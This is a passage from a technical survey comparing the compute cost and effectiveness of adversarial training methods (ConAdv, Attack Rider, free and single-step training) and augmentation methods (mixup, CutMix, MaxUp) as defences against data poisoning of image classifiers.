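plus an error from compressing the gradients that the machines exchange. Here σ measures the noise in the gradients and ε the inexactness of the attack. Using four times as many machines halves the second term. If the number of passes is fixed, though, it also divides U by four, which doubles the first term. The last term doesn't depend on the number of machines at all. The proof assumes that the attacker's search has a single well-behaved peak, which isn't true of deep networks in general, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effects and not to their size.

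Increasing the batch size from 512 to 3,072 reduced robust accuracy from 40.4% to 34.0% and clean accuracy from 62.7% to 57.1%. Setting a separate learning rate for each layer, according to the size of its weights and gradients, raised clean accuracy at the larger batch size to 63.8% and robust accuracy to 38.5%, still about two points lower than at 512.

Ordinary training has the same problem at larger batch sizes. Very large batches tend to lead to "sharp minima", where the loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly, and models trained this way often do worse on new data. Some researchers have used adversarial training as a remedy because it makes the loss surface smoother, although it also makes each update take longer. *Large Batch Size Training of Neural Networks with Adversarial Training* (2018), for instance, uses it to let the batch grow earlier in training.

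### Computing perturbations from slightly old weights

In *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that even a single attack step requires two sequential gradient computations, one for the perturbation and one for the weights. Adversarial training therefore takes at least twice as long as ordinary training, however many processors the developer has. They set out to remove this delay.

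Their method, ConAdv, breaks the dependence by attacking weights that are one update old. While one part of the machine uses batch t to update the weights, another part uses the current weights θ<sub>t</sub> to perturb the images of batch t + 1:

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x L(\theta_t, x, y), \qquad x \in \text{batch } t+1$$

When training reaches batch t + 1, the perturbations are ready but slightly out of date, because the weights are now θ<sub>t+1</sub>. Each update trains on both the clean and perturbed images. The number of operations is unchanged, but the sequential depth falls from two pairs per update to one.

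The effect of using old weights depends on how far the weights move in one update. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the best perturbation for the old weights and the best one for the new weights is at most proportional to the learning rate times the delay. The proof again assumes a well-behaved peak, but in their experiments the old weights did no visible harm. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 passes, ConAdv matched the sequential version to within a tenth of a point at every batch size from 1K to 96K (K means thousand). The table compares ConAdv with ordinary training and with AutoAugment, an augmentation method that applies a learned selection of distortions.

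| Accuracy on clean test images (%) | Batch 1K | 32K | 64K | 96K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5 | 76.9 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| ConAdv | 77.4 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 75.3 |
| ConAdv and AutoAugment | 78.5 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 76.2 |

At a batch size of 96K, a 90-pass run has only about 1,200 updates. The industry benchmark MLPerf sets the usual accuracy target for this model at 75.9%, and only ConAdv combined with AutoAugment reached it at that batch size.

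With enough processors, ConAdv handled 71.3 images per millisecond, compared with 36.1 for sequential adversarial training and 75.7 for ordinary training. ConAdv was therefore almost exactly twice as fast as sequential adversarial training, as expected from overlapping two equal computations. At a batch size of 32K, total training time was 1,191 seconds for sequential adversarial training, 677 for ConAdv and 622 for ordinary training. At 64K, the reported time fell from 592 seconds with sequential adversarial training to 227 with ConAdv, which is harder to explain because the overlap can't save more than half the time.

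ConAdv has had little testing as a defence. Liu and colleagues wanted better clean accuracy at large batch sizes, so they did not measure robust accuracy or resistance to poisoning. They also used only one attack step. A ten-step search takes as long as ten updates, so running it without slowing training would require ten groups of processors, each working on a different future batch. The perturbations would then be about ten updates old, and the bound on the error grows with the delay.

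Bhat and colleagues had already tried something similar with multi-step attacks. They ran the attacker and the trainer on separate graphics cards, without either waiting for the other, and reported a nearly linear speedup as they added cards. On MNIST, training time fell from 4 hours to 9 minutes with comparable robustness. Part of that reduction came from using fewer attack steps, and MNIST is an easy dataset, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

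Kannan and colleagues, by contrast, abandoned asynchronous training on ImageNet because it converged poorly. Their weight gradients were out of date, and an old weight gradient can push the weights in a direction that no longer lowers the loss. An old perturbation is less dangerous because the resulting image is still within the allowed bound and correctly labelled, although it is not the hardest image the attacker could have found.

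### One search for several minibatches

Attack Rider, which Zhan and colleagues introduced in 2025, also works with old perturbations, but it is meant for developers with a small model on powerful hardware. On the four cards where attacking 768 images took about as long as attacking 128, a developer who attacks 128 at a time leaves most of the hardware's capacity unused.

Attack Rider collects b minibatches, runs one search on all of them together, shuffles the results and divides them into b minibatches again. It then makes b ordinary weight updates, one after another. The number of updates and the batch size per update stay the same. The last of the b updates uses perturbations that are b − 1 updates old.

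The speedup follows from counting the time for b minibatches. Let T<sub>atk</sub> be the time for one search and T<sub>upd</sub> the time for one weight update. Standard adversarial training needs b of each, whereas Attack Rider needs one search and b updates. With σ = T<sub>atk</sub>/T<sub>upd</sub>,

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{b\,T_{\text{atk}} + b\,T_{\text{upd}}}{T_{\text{atk}} + b\,T_{\text{upd}}} = \frac{b(\sigma+1)}{\sigma + b}$$

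For plain PGD, σ is roughly K. The number of pairs that must run in sequence per update falls from K + 1 to 1 + K/b. With ten steps (K = 10) and six minibatches (b = 6), it falls from 11 to about 2.7.

Zhan and colleagues also combine Attack Rider with Bullet Train, an existing method that attacks only the 20% to 40% of images closest to the model's decision boundary. If Bullet Train attacks 40% of each minibatch, the attacked images from five minibatches make up two full minibatches. Setting b = 5 and σ = 10 gives a speedup of 5 × 11/15, or 3.67.

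The measured speedups on CIFAR-10 were somewhat lower than the formula predicts. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM is a one-step method. Bullet Train's figure of 5.3 is an average because the share of images it attacks changes during training.

| Base method | Minibatches per search | Minutes before | Minutes after | Predicted speedup | Measured speedup | Robust accuracy before and after (%) |
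|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 6 | 162 | 47 | 4.13 | 3.42 | 46.7, 46.8 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 6 | 185 | 65 | 3.27 | 2.86 | 48.7, 48.8 |
| Bullet Train with PGD | 5.3 | 173 | 58 | 3.81 | 2.98 | 45.6, 45.0 |
| N-FGSM, 1 step | 6 | 36 | 24 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 43.6, 43.3 |

The formula overestimates the speedup because it assumes an attack step takes as long as a weight update and ignores other fixed overheads. Ten-step PGD still became more than three times as fast, with no loss of robust accuracy and a drop of less than a point in clean accuracy, so perturbations up to five updates old were evidently good enough. Bullet Train on its own took 173 minutes, against 162 for plain PGD. It attacks fewer images, but that saves no time on an under-used GPU.

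Zhan and colleagues also tried skipping the division and updating the model once on all six minibatches together. Training then took 32 minutes instead of 47, but robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 42.6% because of the same large-batch problem, which appeared even at a batch size of 768.

The method needs spare GPU capacity. On Tiny ImageNet, where the images are larger and the GPUs could handle only two minibatches per search, the speedup for PGD was 1.5. A WideResNet-34-10 with a batch size of 128 uses all the capacity of a single RTX 4090. Zhan and colleagues say their method is not meant for large vision or language models, or for developers who have ample data and prefer large batches.

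### Could the attack steps themselves run in parallel?

Every method so far runs the K steps of a single search in sequence. No one seems to have published an attempt to run the steps of a PGD search in parallel during adversarial training. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) finds a lot of redundant computation between one attack step and the next, but removing it reduces the work in each step, and the steps still run one after another.

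Numerical mathematicians have methods for running sequential iterations in parallel. These methods treat all the intermediate points as unknowns, guess the whole path, and then correct every part of it simultaneously, repeating until the path is consistent. Araújo, Krzysik and De Sterck (2026), in *Parallel-in-iteration optimization using multigrid reduction-in-time*, apply this approach to gradient descent. They guess the path using an approximate step that takes little compute and covers many real steps, then refine the segments on separate processors. On convex problems that needed between 8,503 and 369,612 steps, they estimate speedups of about 3 to 27. The largest speedup would need 3,697 processors, and the estimates exclude communication time.

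Their formula shows why this won't help with a short attack. In the two-level version of the method, the best possible speedup for a chain of N steps is

$$S = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{2\sqrt{2\alpha}\; R}$$

where R is the number of rounds of correction and α is the time of an approximate step divided by that of a real one. In their experiments R was about 7 to 10. With R = 8 and α = 1, which is better than they achieved, a ten-step chain gives S = 0.14, so the parallel version would take about seven times as long as the sequential one. The chain would need more than 512 steps to break even.

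Gonzalez's Stanford thesis, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), studies when a different family of methods, based on Newton's method, works. These methods need at most T rounds for a chain of T steps, so a saving is not guaranteed. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of T if the process is stable, meaning that small differences between two paths die out. If the process is unstable, the methods converge too slowly to be useful.

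A PGD search looks like a poor candidate for using Newton's method to compute its steps in parallel. A ten-step search leaves little time to save, and each round of Newton's method takes more computation than a PGD step. Newton's method also relies on knowing how each point changes when the previous one changes slightly. The sign function in PGD discards most of that information, because a slight change in the image usually leaves all the signs unchanged.

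There are also theoretical limits on what any parallel method can achieve. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) counts the rounds of queries an algorithm must make in sequence when each round can include a very large number of queries. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) shows that plain gradient descent, which makes one query per round, remains optimal for up to roughly √d rounds, where d is the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so √d is about 55, well above the ten steps PGD usually takes. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) gives a related limit for searches in which each coordinate has its own bound, as in PGD.

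These results concern the hardest convex problems and omit constants and logarithmic factors. An attack on a neural network is not a convex problem and might be easier than the worst case. The theorems therefore don't rule out a parallel attack, but they make a general-purpose parallel method unlikely.

### Augmentation has no such chain

Random crops, mixup, CutMix and cutout don't use the model's weights or gradients, so they don't have to wait for the previous update. Ordinary processor cores can prepare the next minibatches while the graphics card trains on the current one. Each update still takes one forward and one backward pass, so the minimum time remains about 5 minutes in the example with 50,000 images and 40 passes over the data. Only MaxUp has to run its copies through the model first, though it can run them all at once.

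The benefit of augmentation also depends on the number of updates. Liu and colleagues found that it shrinks as the batch grows and eventually becomes a loss. AutoAugment raised accuracy from 76.9% to 77.5% at a batch size of 1K, by 0.3 points at 64K, and not at all at 96K. It lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 72.9% at 128K and from 64.7% to 62.5% at 256K.

They attribute this to the greater variety of augmented data, which means the model needs more updates to learn from them. At a batch size of 256K, a 90-pass run on ImageNet has only about 450 updates, compared with more than 110,000 at 1K. ConAdv still gained one point at 96K, where AutoAugment gained nothing, so the adversarial method was the better way to use extra processors at that size. Adding AutoAugment to ConAdv gained another 0.9 points, which suggests that augmentation can still help at that batch size if something else steadies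 the training.

This is unlikely to matter for most work on poisoning. A batch of 256K is five times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and AutoAugment still helped at batch sizes up to 32K. Liu and colleagues tested only AutoAugment and measured only clean accuracy, so it is unclear whether mixup or CutMix protects less against poisons at the same batch sizes.

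## Ways to make adversarial training cheaper

To reduce the total computation in adversarial training, and not just the running time, a developer has to compute fewer gradients. Researchers have found several ways to do this with little loss of robustness to test-time attacks, but few have tested them on poisoned data.

### "Free" training: two gradients from one backward pass

An ordinary backward pass stops one matrix multiplication short of the input gradient. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, add that last multiplication and use both gradients:

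1. Add the current perturbation δ to a minibatch. At the start of training δ is zero.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the weight gradient and the input gradient.
3. Update the weights with the first, move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the second, and clip δ to the bound.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the minibatch has had m updates, then go on to the next minibatch and keep δ as the starting point.

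Each update takes one forward-backward pair, or about 3F of compute, the same as in ordinary training. To keep the number of updates the same, the developer divides the number of passes through the data by m. With m = 8, a 200-pass run becomes 25 passes in which the model trains on each minibatch eight times in a row. The weights change after every attack step, so the search never finishes against a fixed model.

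The table gives results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255. Robust accuracy is against 20-step PGD.

| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Free, m = 2 | 816 | 91.5 | 33.9 |
| Free, m = 4 | 800 | 87.8 | 41.2 |
| Free, m = 8 | 785 | 86.0 | 46.8 |
| Free, m = 10 | 785 | 83.9 | 46.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 5,418 | 87.3 | 45.8 |

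Free training with m = 8 matched the robust accuracy of seven-step PGD training in a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was about a point lower. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports almost the same robust accuracy, 46.1%, for free training on the larger WideResNet-34-10.

However, that saving depends on a long training schedule. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, repeated the comparison with two standard speed-ups: lower-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises from zero to a peak and then falls back. They then looked for the fewest passes each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy. The table counts each replay of a minibatch as part of a separate pass.

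| Method | Passes | Seconds per pass | Pairs per update | Passes × pairs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 104.9 | 8 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.1 | 1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single step, random start | 15 | 25.4 | 2 | 30 | 6.3 |

Free training and PGD needed the same number of sequential pairs and took the same time. If the PGD code skipped unused weight gradients, PGD would need fewer operations than free training, because 10 passes at 17F per update come to less than 80 passes at 3F. Free training therefore saves time or operations only over a PGD run that makes more passes than it needs.

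### A single step from a random start

The single-step method in the last row is a version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is older than PGD. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full bound in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers had dismissed it as a training method because the resulting models resisted FGSM but not PGD. Wong and colleagues found that it works much better from a random starting point:

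$$\delta = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y))\big), \qquad \delta_0 \sim \text{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

Single-step adversarial training uses PGD with one large step. Each update takes 5F, where F is the compute for one forward pass, or 1.7 times the compute of ordinary training. It also requires two forward-backward pairs that run one after the other.

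Robust accuracy depends heavily on the step size α. With a bound of 8/255 and a random start, a step of 8/255 gave 44.0% robust accuracy, 10/255 gave 46.1%, and 16/255 gave 0%. A step of 8/255 from the clean image also gave 0%. In both failed runs, the attack pushes practically every pixel value exactly to the limit, so the model never trains on smaller changes. With a step of 10/255 from a random start, about 62% of the values end up at the limit and the rest are spread out inside it.

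In Wong and colleagues' results, the single-step method produced less robust models than PGD, though they describe it as just as effective. It reached 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD, with the same speed-ups and a longer run, reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. On ImageNet, with a bound of 2/255, single-step training took 12 hours on four graphics cards and free training took 52. Both reached 43% robust accuracy, but free training had higher clean accuracy (64% against 61%).

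### Catastrophic overfitting

The collapse to 0% is known as catastrophic overfitting. A single-step attack relies on the loss rising steadily from the starting point to where the step lands. The model trains only on images at the end of the step, so it can lower the loss there while the loss halfway along rises. The attack then steps over the peak and produces an image that the model classifies easily. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop at the peak. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) plotted the loss during a collapse and found the highest values in the middle of the allowed region.

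The usual training measurements, clean accuracy and accuracy against FGSM, don't reveal catastrophic overfitting. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using single-step attacks with a random start and a bound of 16/255. At its best, the model had 54.7% clean accuracy, 34.3% accuracy against FGSM and 26.0% against ten-step PGD. Its accuracy against PGD collapsed in the thirteenth pass through the training data. By the end of training, that accuracy was zero, while clean accuracy had risen to 80.8% and accuracy against FGSM to 76.6%.

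A developer can catch the collapse by occasionally running a multi-step attack on one training minibatch. A ten-step check takes about 21F, so running one every hundred updates adds about 4% to the compute of single-step training. Wong and colleagues stopped training when the check showed a sudden drop in accuracy. This improved the two failed runs above, but only to 38.9% and 40.4%, several points below the run that never collapsed.

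Preventing the collapse is better, and *SORA* (2026) lists dozens of attempts, many of which add randomness or adjust the step size. Their compute costs differ widely:

- **More noise.** N-FGSM, the one-step method that Zhan and colleagues tested with Attack Rider, starts from stronger noise and skips the clipping. It needs no extra passes.
- **Gradient alignment.** This adds a penalty when the input gradient at the clean image and the one at a random nearby point have different directions. Computing the penalty's effect on the weights means differentiating a gradient, and training takes about five times as long as ordinary training.
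- **Checking the loss.** The developer measures the loss at several points along the attack direction. The extra forward passes bring training time to about four times that of ordinary training.
- **Adaptive steps.** Huang, Fan and colleagues found that images with large input gradients collapse first, so they give those images smaller steps. The attack has already computed the gradients, so the extra work is negligible.
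- **A weight penalty.** Zhao and colleagues noticed that collapsed models have some weights far from the average in their layer, and they penalise such outliers. This also adds almost no time.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to changes in the weights. Standard weight regularisation, which keeps all weights small, failed to prevent the collapse in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

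The table compares several remedies on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 16/255. Each remedy was run three times, and the results are for the models at the end of training.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | 50-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Runs without collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Gradient alignment | 70.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 of 3 |
| *ZeroGrad* (ignores the smallest gradients) | 75.6 | 16.8 | 10.9 | 3 of 3 |
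| Weight penalty, random start | 74.8 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 3 of 3 |
| Weight penalty, start from earlier perturbations | 65.3 | 32.7 | 22.2 | 3 of 3 |

The remedy in the table that uses the most compute failed every time, while those that add almost none kept training stable. The weight penalty is Zhao and colleagues' own method, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods. Still, the results suggest that a developer no longer needs four or five times the compute of ordinary training to get this stability.

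A defender against poisoning may have to train with a bound of 16/255 to match the attacker's, and single-step training becomes less stable as the bound grows.

### Attacking fewer images

The simplest way to attack fewer images is to discard some of the data. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) pruned the data once, early in a single-step adversarial training run on CIFAR-10. With all the data, training took 30 minutes and gave 44.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Discarding a random 20% of the images cut the time to 26 minutes and accuracy to 39.6%. Discarding 60% cut them to 16 minutes and 33.5%. Selecting images by their loss worked worse than random selection, giving 25.3% accuracy when 60% were discarded.

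Pruning the data reduces the number of sequential updates in each pass. But saving four minutes does not justify losing five points of robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues saved far more time by keeping all the data and making fewer passes.

A developer can instead keep every image but attack only some. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each minibatch with ten-step PGD. They favour images with a small margin, which is the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. The loss also includes every image in its original form.

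On CIFAR-10, this gave 40.3% robust accuracy, compared with 38.0% for attacking every image and 30.2% for attacking a random quarter. These figures look doubtful because the test attack may have been weak. An ordinary model scored 11.6% in the same test, whereas Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary model scored zero against 20-step PGD. The paper gives no AutoAttack results in its tables.

The time saved was also modest. Attacking a quarter of the images takes 5F instead of 20F. Choosing the images adds 1F, and the update on all the originals and the attacked quarter adds 3.75F. The total is 9.75F, 58% below the 23F for full PGD. But training time fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, although Ye and colleagues call this nearly a twofold reduction. Fixed overheads on the graphics card could explain the shortfall, as with Bullet Train. The selected images still need all ten steps, so the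 minimum time doesn't fall.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces friendly adversarial training, which varies the number of attack steps per image. It stops the search soon after the model misclassifies the image, which also avoids training on examples so distorted that the classes mix. This saves many backward passes, especially early in training, when the model is easy to fool. Each update still has to wait for the image in the minibatch that needs the most steps, so the sequential depth can be as high as with full PGD.

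### Keeping a perturbation for later

Another way to save steps is to start each search where an earlier one ended. ATTA, a method that Huang, Fan and colleagues build on, stores the perturbation for each image and improves it by one step on the next pass. The number of operations is the same as for single-step training, but the perturbations build up over many passes. Storing them takes extra memory. CIFAR-10 needs about 154 million values, which is manageable, but ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels needs about 200 billion, or 200 gigabytes at one byte each.

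Free training avoids the storage by reusing the perturbation on the next minibatch, even though it was made for different images. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method in interpretability research. It splits the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple parts and trains a second network to predict which parts matter for a given text. To test the predictions, an adversary partly or fully switches off parts predicted not to matter, choosing the combination that changes the model's output most. The adversary thus perturbs the model's weights rather than its input.

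Restarting this search for every batch would take too many steps, so the adversary keeps its settings between batches and updates them three times per training step. The last of these updates shares its backward pass with the training update, as in free training. Each training update therefore needs three sequential forward-backward passes, no matter how long the adversary has been improving its settings.

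Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the result with a fresh adversary, which starts a new search on every batch and takes more steps, because training could leave the persistent adversary stuck in a poor local maximum where it would stop finding errors. At the end of training, the average change in the model's output was 0.57 under the persistent adversary and 0.93 under the fresh one. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so this gap doesn't measure exactly how much the persistent adversary missed. But more steps clearly found more errors in another test, where the change rose from 0.83 with 20 steps of a fresh search to 25 with 160.

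With every method in this section, a model can learn to resist only the low-compute attack it trains against, so the developer needs to test it with a stronger one.

### Compute and depth compared

The table's figures are for code that doesn't compute unused weight gradients. They are per update, so a method that needs more passes will use more compute over a whole run.

| Method | Operations per update | Multiple of ordinary training | Pairs in sequence | Main drawback |
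|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3F | 1.0 | 1 | No robustness |
| PGD, 10 steps | 23F | 7.7 | 11 | Compute and time |
| Free | 3F | 1.0 | 1 | Needs many updates |
| Single step, random start | 5F | 1.7 | 2 | Can collapse |
| Single step, adaptive step size | 5F | 1.7 | 2 | Stores a perturbation per image |
| Single step, gradient alignment | – | about 5 (in time) | about 3 | Compute, and can still collapse |
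| Single step on pruned data | 5F | 1.7, with fewer updates | 2 | Loses robust and clean accuracy |
| PGD, 10 steps on a quarter of images | 9.75F | 3.3 | 11, plus a forward pass | Saves little time |
| Persistent perturbation, 3 updates | 7F | 2.3 | 3 | Adversary can get stuck |

The last row applies Bushnaq and colleagues' schedule to an image classifier, which nobody seems to have tried.

### Do the cheap versions stop poisons?

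The robust accuracies above come from models trained on clean data, so they can't be used to answer this question. The most direct evidence is in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023), which compared single-step and ten-step training on availability poisons.

The table gives the clean accuracy of models trained with various defence bounds after all of CIFAR-10 was perturbed by up to 8/255. Error-minimising noise comes from *Unlearnable Examples*. Block noise adds the same pattern of 16 uniform regions to every image in a class. Robust noise comes from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* and is meant to survive adversarial training.

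| Poison | Attack steps | Bound 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 10 | 69.9 | 76.5 | 72.1 | 67.2 |
| Error-minimising noise | 1 | 10.6 | 23.7 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| Block noise | 10 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 72.7 | 67.6 |
| Block noise | 1 | 43.8 | 58.7 | 75.8 | 72.9 |
| Robust noise | 10 | 46.0 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 63.2 |
| Robust noise | 1 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 65.1 | 72.8 |

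Zhu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't need a strong attack. This is roughly right when the defender's bound is at least as large as the attacker's. At a bound of 8/255, one step did about as well as ten on two of the three poisons. In a separate comparison at the same bound, single-step training was 2 to 6 points less accurate than PGD across five kinds of poison.

At smaller bounds, single-step training often failed. Against error-minimising noise with a bound of 4/255, ten-step training reached 70% accuracy, while single-step training reached 11%, no better than guessing. Developers seldom know the attacker's bound, so the extra steps give them more room for error. On CIFAR-100, however, one step did as well as ten against error-minimising noise, even at 4/255.

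Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. On CIFAR-10 with one noise pattern per class and a poison bound of 8/255, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 9.9% to 86.3%. It took 36.8 minutes, 2.4 times as long as the 15.4 minutes for ordinary training. One or two attack steps would produce that ratio, so this was probably a faster variant too. Their weight penalty alone took 15.5 minutes and did as well as adversarial training against poisons of up to 6/255, but reached only 46.6% at 8/255.

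Another option is to attack a much smaller model. Zhu and colleagues adversarially train a two-layer network, use it to perturb the whole dataset once, and then train the real model on the result with strong augmentation. This took about 80 minutes, against 270 for standard adversarial training. Accuracy on error-minimising noise was 88%, four points above the best adversarial training result. Accuracy on error-maximising noise, which raises the loss instead of lowering it, was only 61%, compared with 85% for adversarial training. The method relies heavily on augmentation, since the perturbations alone gave only 11% accuracy on error-minimising noise.

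No published work seems to test free training on any kind of poison, or single-step training on backdoors or targeted poisons. Results on availability poisons can't substitute for these tests, because the inequality of Tao and colleagues has little bearing on backdoors or targeted poisons.

Attacking only selected images is also untested, and there is reason to doubt that it would work. Unlearnable images have near-zero loss and therefore a wide margin. The rule that Ye and colleagues use favours images with small margins, so in a partly poisoned dataset it would use most of the attack steps on the clean images. Their loss also includes the original version of every image, so the model could still learn the noise from the poisoned ones.

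## Setting up augmentation defences and what they cost

Data augmentation adds so little computation that developers can use it in every training run, even without signs of tampering. How well it protects a model depends on the kind of poison and on whether the attacker prepared for it.

### The four procedures

If each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, k-way mixup combines k examples as

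$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i y_i$$

where the weights λ<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced mixup, average two images at a time. They shuffle a copy of the minibatch and average it with the original, so they don't have to load any extra data.

The mixing weight comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where a higher α tends to mix the images more evenly. At α = 1 every weight is equally likely, and the heavier image makes up 75% of the mix on average. On ImageNet, values between 0.1 and 0.4 gave the best accuracy. At α = 0.2 the heavier image averages about 90%, so tuning α for accuracy leads to much less mixing than setting it to 1. Borgnia and colleagues used α = 1 in their 2020 poisoning experiments. To mix more than two images, they drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution.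 The heaviest image in a four-way mix then averages 52%.

CutMix combines two images with a mask M, a grid of ones that contains a rectangle of zeros:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For images W pixels wide and H pixels high, the procedure of Yun and colleagues is:

1. Draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1.
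2. Take a rectangle of width W√(1−λ) and height H√(1−λ), which covers a share 1−λ of the image.
3. Choose its position at random.
4. Copy that rectangle from x<sub>B</sub> into x<sub>A</sub>, and divide the label by area.

If the rectangle extends past the edge of the image, the label should be mixed in proportion to the area that remains inside. Cutout uses the same kind of mask M but no second image, so the training image is M ⊙ x.

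With m augmented copies of each example, the objective of MaxUp is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{j \le m} L(\theta, \tilde{x}_j, y) \Big]$$

Gong and colleagues train with ordinary augmentation for the first five passes through the data, then switch to MaxUp. The poisoning experiments used the same delay, with four cutouts per image.

### Counting the cost

*Efficient Model Performance Estimation via Feature Histories* (2021) reports that a ResNet-18 forward pass on one CIFAR image takes 0.56 billion operations, with a multiplication and an addition together counted as one. Counting them separately gives about 1.1 billion operations for the forward pass and 3.4 billion for an ordinary update.

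Two-way mixup needs two multiplications and one addition for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 9,200 operations, and four-way mixup needs about 21,500. Even four-way mixup increases the computation in an update by only about 0.0006%. CutMix and cutout only copy or overwrite pixel values, which takes no arithmetic. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) calls cutout "effectively computationally free" because it can run during data loading.

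Longer training may be the larger source of added computation. Yun and colleagues found that CutMix, cutout and mixup needed more passes to converge on ImageNet, so they trained every model for 300 passes. The more usual number is 90, so this multiplies the computation by 3.3, about twice the factor of 1.7 for single-step adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues also found that mixup helped more with longer training, lowering the error of a ResNet-50 by 0.2 points after 90 passes and by 1.5 points after 200. These longer schedules are meant to improve accuracy on clean data, though, and the poisoning experiments below used only 40 or 80 passes on CIFAR-10.

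MaxUp does add computation. Running m copies forward takes mF, and the update on the worst copy takes the usual 3F, so the cost relative to ordinary training is

$$\frac{m+3}{3}$$

With four copies this is 7F, or 2.3 times ordinary training. Gong and colleagues call the overhead insignificant, which is fair compared with the 23F of ten-step PGD but not compared with ordinary training. It is also more than the 5F of single-step adversarial training. A developer with enough memory can save 1F by keeping the intermediate results for all the copies and running the backward pass directly on the worst one.

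With enough processors, MaxUp lengthens each training step by only one forward pass, however many copies it uses. If a forward pass takes half as long as a forward-backward pair, the 40-pass run that took 5 minutes with ordinary training would take at least about 7.5 minutes with MaxUp, while ten-step PGD took 57 minutes.

Adding copies gives diminishing returns. For copies made with random Gaussian noise of size σ, Gong and colleagues prove that MaxUp approximately minimises

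$$L(\theta, x, y) + c\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2, \qquad c \propto \sigma\sqrt{\log m}$$

The second term penalises a model whose loss changes quickly around a training image. Ordinary augmentation averages over the copies, so the increases and decreases in loss cancel and there is no such penalty. The factor c is the expected maximum of m random draws, about 1.03σ for four copies and 1.77σ for sixteen. Going from four copies to sixteen therefore makes the penalty 1.7 times as strong and takes 2.7 times as much training compute.

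By a similar approximation, random search can be much weaker than a gradient-based attack. A gradient-based attack with bound ε raises the loss by about ε‖∇<sub>x</sub>L‖<sub>1</sub>, where the norm is the sum of the sizes of all 3,072 entries. That sum can be up to 55 times the norm in the MaxUp formula, so for changes of similar size per pixel, one gradient step can raise the loss up to about 50 times as much as the best of four random tries. The gradient step also takes less compute, at 2F compared with 4F for the four tries. However, MaxUp works with distortions such as cutout, which PGD doesn't search over.

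### Why mixing and cutting might stop a poison

Mixup has to work by disrupting the fine adjustment of the poison, because the attacker chose the pixels for their effect on the gradient at one particular image, and the gradient at a mixture is different. Dilution is a simpler explanation, but it isn't enough on its own. An equal four-way mix shrinks a perturbation of 16/255 to 4/255, and the other three images are probably clean, but each image also appears in four times as many mixes, so the total amount of poison in a pass doesn't change. If the model responded to perturbations in strict proportion to their size, mixing would achieve little.

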